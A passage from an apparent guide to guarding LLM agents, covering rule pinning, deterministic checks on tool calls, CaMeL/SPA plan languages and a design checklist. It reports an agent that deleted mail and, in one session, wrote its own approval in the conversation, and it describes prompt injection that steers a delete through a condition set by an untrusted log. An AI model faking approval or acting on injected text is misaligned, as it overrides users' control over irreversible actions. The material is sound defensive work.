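The small models often proposed forbidden actions even with the rule pinned, so they evidently couldn't apply it reliably. Pinning worked far better for the larger models in Chen's tests, but the guard is useful for models of either size. The guard scored perfectly, but the records that told it what to block also defined what counted as a violation. The test therefore shows that the guard enforces the rules as written, but not that the records capture everything the maintainer meant.

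A check like this would also have helped in the mailbox experiment. The agent couldn't have deleted anything on its own if the delete tool had required the user to approve each deletion with a button outside the conversation. Text in the conversation must not count as approval, because in one session the agent wrote the approval itself.

To enforce a ban on deleting release artifacts, a check outside the model needs tool calls that show which file would be deleted. A call to a dedicated delete tool names the file, but a general command line offers many ways to delete one, including running a script whose name doesn't show that it deletes anything. The developer should therefore give the agent the dedicated tool and block it from deleting release artifacts any other way.

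The check must also examine the conditions that led to the action. For example, a plan might delete the artifacts only if a reader answers "passed". Even if every value in the delete call comes from a trusted source, a stranger's log determines whether the call runs. SPA's check covers this case because it tracks the conditions in a plan as well as the data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which labels that follow only the data let private information leak through such a condition.

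The language a plan is written in affects how well software can check the plan. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features such as exceptions make it hard to guarantee where information goes, and recommends a simpler, purpose-built language. SPA uses such a language, with only six kinds of step.

Some rules can't be written as records because they depend on meaning. Software can recognise a deletion, a refund above $100, an email to an outside address or an export of a particular database field, but it can't reliably decide whether a report hints at an unreleased feature, whether a file is "obviously clutter" or whether a reply to a contributor is tactful. A developer can sometimes enforce a stricter rule instead, such as holding every message to an outsider until a person has read it. This protects the unreleased feature but also delays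 harmless messages.

### Choosing a design

The choice depends on how serious the action is, whether the rule can be written as code, and how much untrusted text the agent has to read.

1. List everything the agent's tools can do, and start with actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, sending money or publishing a secret.
2. If software can express the rule for such an action, add a deterministic check, even if the model nearly always obeys the rule.
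3. If it can't, require a person's approval or remove the tool. Pinning alone is acceptable only for actions that are cheap to reverse.
4. If the agent reads little untrusted text, keep one context, with pinned rules and a preflight check.
5. If it reads a lot but needs only a few facts, use readers without tools and limit the length and number of their answers.
6. If it needs detailed findings, use subagents with their own copies of the applicable rules, and cap the total length of their reports.
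7. If many independent documents can answer the same question, use one context per document and combine the answers, with a quota on untrusted retrieval slots.

For the repository agent, deletion is irreversible and the rule is easy to express, so the check against the verification service comes first. Readers can handle the routine logs. When a build fails for an unclear reason, a subagent without a delete tool can read the whole log and send back a short diagnosis.
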